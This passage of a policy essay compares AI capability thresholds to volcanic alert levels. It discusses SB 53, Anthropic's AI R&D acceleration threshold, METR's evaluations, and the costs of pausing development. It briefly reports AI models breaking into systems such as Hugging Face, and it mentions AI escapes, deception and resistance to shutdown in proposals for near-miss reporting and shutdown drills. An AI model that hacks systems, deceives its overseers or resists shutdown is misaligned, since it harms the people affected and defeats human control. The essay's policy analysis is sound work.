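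The laws may also miss some of the models they were meant for. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that to train. SB 53 also counts later rounds of training, so it may still cover some of these models. But a computing threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

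California may go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Newsom has already signed two narrower laws, one on organisations that verify AI safety and one creating a register of AI auditors. His term ends in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide whether to grant the shutdown power.

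### How capability thresholds differ from alert levels

Capability thresholds, like volcanic alert levels, let people prepare actions without understanding the measurements behind them. A company's security staff, for example, can plan what to do when a model reaches a threshold without knowing how researchers test it.

The scientists who monitored Pinatubo had no financial stake in the volcano, but an AI developer often tests a model that it built and earns money from. The same company often chooses the threshold, decides whether the model has crossed it, and pays for any action that follows. Even an honest company may find reasons to judge that a borderline result falls below the threshold.

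The measurements are also becoming less reliable as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. At Pinatubo, by contrast, growing volcanic unrest made the danger easier to see.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI development. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they would have in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

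In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk.

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed its threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from its models at that time was low. Most of the relevant researchers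 at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

METR then studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Most of its team concluded that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, a score combining many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. The measured speed-up is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, which fall on either side of the threshold.

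The choice of measure matters even more. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that researchers could speed up this much while models improve only twice as fast, because capabilities depend on computing power as well as better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

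Finding better methods, in turn, takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × computing power)

In the model, with the same computers, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra adds that discoveries get harder to make, which could raise the present figure to about ten. The model is very simple and the polls are weak evidence, but a threshold based on researchers' speed would clearly have been reached much earlier than one based on the models' progress.

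Anthropic disclosed its decision in filings for its share sale. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

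Anthropic was right to count expected progress. A benchmark can show that research has sped up only after researchers have built the better model, so waiting for proof uses up lead time. Punongbayan's early move to Level 5 at Pinatubo also preserved lead time. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecasts, and the filing does not give the size or date of the acceleration Anthropic expects.

Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting its threshold and would publish more reports. Its policy for this stage includes recording critical development work, using AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems, and testing more systematically whether models behave as intended. The policy lists more demanding steps only as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

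None of the company's own steps requires it to slow down. On 4 December it published a chart showing that an unreleased model from November was well ahead of its best public one. Not requiring a slowdown may be a reasonable response to an early warning, since METR had judged the July models' risk to be low. But it means nobody has yet seen whether crossing one of these thresholds can stop a company from doing something it wants to do.

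### What outside evaluators can see and say

METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster. Volcanologists do not have this problem, since publishing earthquake records cannot make an eruption more likely. If Anthropic is right, publishing all the evidence would add to the danger, but the redactions also protect the company's commercial secrets.

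A government body could read the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Their presence would make bad news harder to overlook, but the company could still withdraw the invitation.

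Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

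The public facts do not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what staff tell outsiders, and an evaluator needs to hear things the company would rather keep private. Even if OpenAI acted fairly, its employees now have a reason to say less until someone clarifies the limits. The three researchers fear that messages about the dismissals have already discouraged open disagreement.

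The law gives such employees limited help. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who it protects. A simple remedy would be for the developer and evaluator to agree in writing, before an assessment begins, on what staff may discuss and who settles disputes.

### Whether there is a precedent

Bangladesh, Odisha and Taiwan built their institutions after disasters that killed many people. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 are not known to have killed anyone, but they have already changed some politicians' minds. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The November proposals resulted from that order.

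The incidents also showed that California had prepared for a different kind of event. State officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. The rule therefore leaves out near misses that a state could learn from before anyone dies. Odisha had a similar gap in its preparations for Cyclone Titli. It evacuated the coast, but people died in the inland hills.

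A lasting institution can form without deaths. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The accident killed nobody at the time, but later that year American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They had a common interest in doing so, because a second accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. AI companies may have a similar interest. But the nuclear industry also had a regulator that could close a plant, and AI companies have no equivalent in the United States.

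AI developers and governments can also borrow precedents from other fields. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for reporting near misses in American aviation, and a similar system could collect reports of failed escapes and attempted deception by AI models. At Pinatubo, the Krafft video's footage of other volcanoes helped persuade people, partly because Pinatubo's ash flows and mudflows would behave much like those in the video. Experts disagree about what an AI catastrophe would look like, so a film of one would persuade fewer people.

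Exercises might be more useful. A company could rehearse shutting down a model that is running thousands of copies and has access to its own code. This would show who has to approve the shutdown, how long it takes, and which customers or safety systems depend on the model. It would be a weak test for a model that resists shutdown, but it could expose a practical failure, like the radio call that never got through to Armero, before an emergency.

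### Precautions ranked by cost

The table ranks precautions roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive for a developer.

| Precaution | Main cost | How easily a developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Staff time and embarrassment | Easily, though published details stay public |
| Outside testing | Staff time and the risk of leaks | Easily |
| Monitoring AI systems used in research | Computing power and slower work | Easily |
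| Delaying a release | Lost sales | Easily, unless customers have left |
| Pausing development alone | Lost sales and a lost lead | Only in part |
| Coordinated pause | Delay across the industry and the cost of checking compliance | Possible, but companies may disagree about when to restart |

Reporting and outside testing are cheap enough to justify even if the danger is quite unlikely. They do not reduce the danger by themselves, so they are worth the money mainly if someone acts on the results.

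Delaying a model release costs much more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would add 10% to that, delaying it by a month would cost $560 million in sales. At $4 million per life, the value used for the invented volcanic town, that equals 140 lives. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a disaster that kills 1.4 million people by 0.01 percentage points. But the company would bear the whole cost, and nearly all the benefit would go to people outside it.

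Competition raises the cost of acting alone and reduces the benefit. Suppose a three-month pause costs a company $1 billion if its rivals also pause, but $4 billion if they continue and take its customers. Suppose also that pausing alone prevents only half as much harm as a joint pause, because a rival may build the dangerous system instead. Pausing alone then costs four times as much for half the benefit, so the cost-loss ratio is eight times as high. A precaution can therefore be worthwhile for the industry as a whole without being worthwhile for any company acting alone.

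Anthropic's position fits this calculation. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company asked AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their successors. Mowshowitz reads its October filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. The company may sincerely want a slowdown but keep racing until one happens.

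A shared limit might make it easier for AI companies to be cautious. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. The loss falls as models improve. Each company would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to do things such as write code, so a company could stop at the limit and still make its models more capable.

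### The case against delay

People who oppose strong precautions have good arguments. Ziosi describes the dilemma for governments, which may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early. The Y2K campaigns spent money on fax machines and microwave ovens that probably needed no attention. METR's low estimate of the risk from Anthropic's July models suggests that a halt that month would have prevented little immediate harm. Sceptics could then have called the halt a false alarm, which might have made another halt harder to justify.

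Delaying AI could also lead to deaths. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI able to build its successors could bring enormous benefits in science and healthcare, but also a greater risk of losing control. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine. Each month of delay would then mean about 83,000 more deaths. A month's pause would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of a disaster killing ten million people by more than 0.8 percentage points. If the disaster would kill everyone, a reduction of about one in 100,000 would be enough. Much of the disagreement about a pause is therefore about whether human extinction is a realistic possibility.

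These figures assume that a pause holds back every benefit of AI. A narrower pause could stop companies from training more capable systems while doctors and scientists went on using the existing ones. That would lead to fewer deaths than a full pause, though some cures may need the more capable systems. A pause by careful companies could also let less careful ones catch up, and a government with the power to shut down AI systems might use that power against companies it disliked.

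The benefit of a pause depends on what researchers learn during it. If nobody improves the monitoring of AI systems during a month-long pause, the pause only postpones the danger. Pachocki's proposal addresses this by requiring companies to reach a safety milestone before they continue. But if they cannot reach it, or cannot agree that they have, the pause could last much longer than anyone intended, as the evacuation of Guadeloupe did in 1976.
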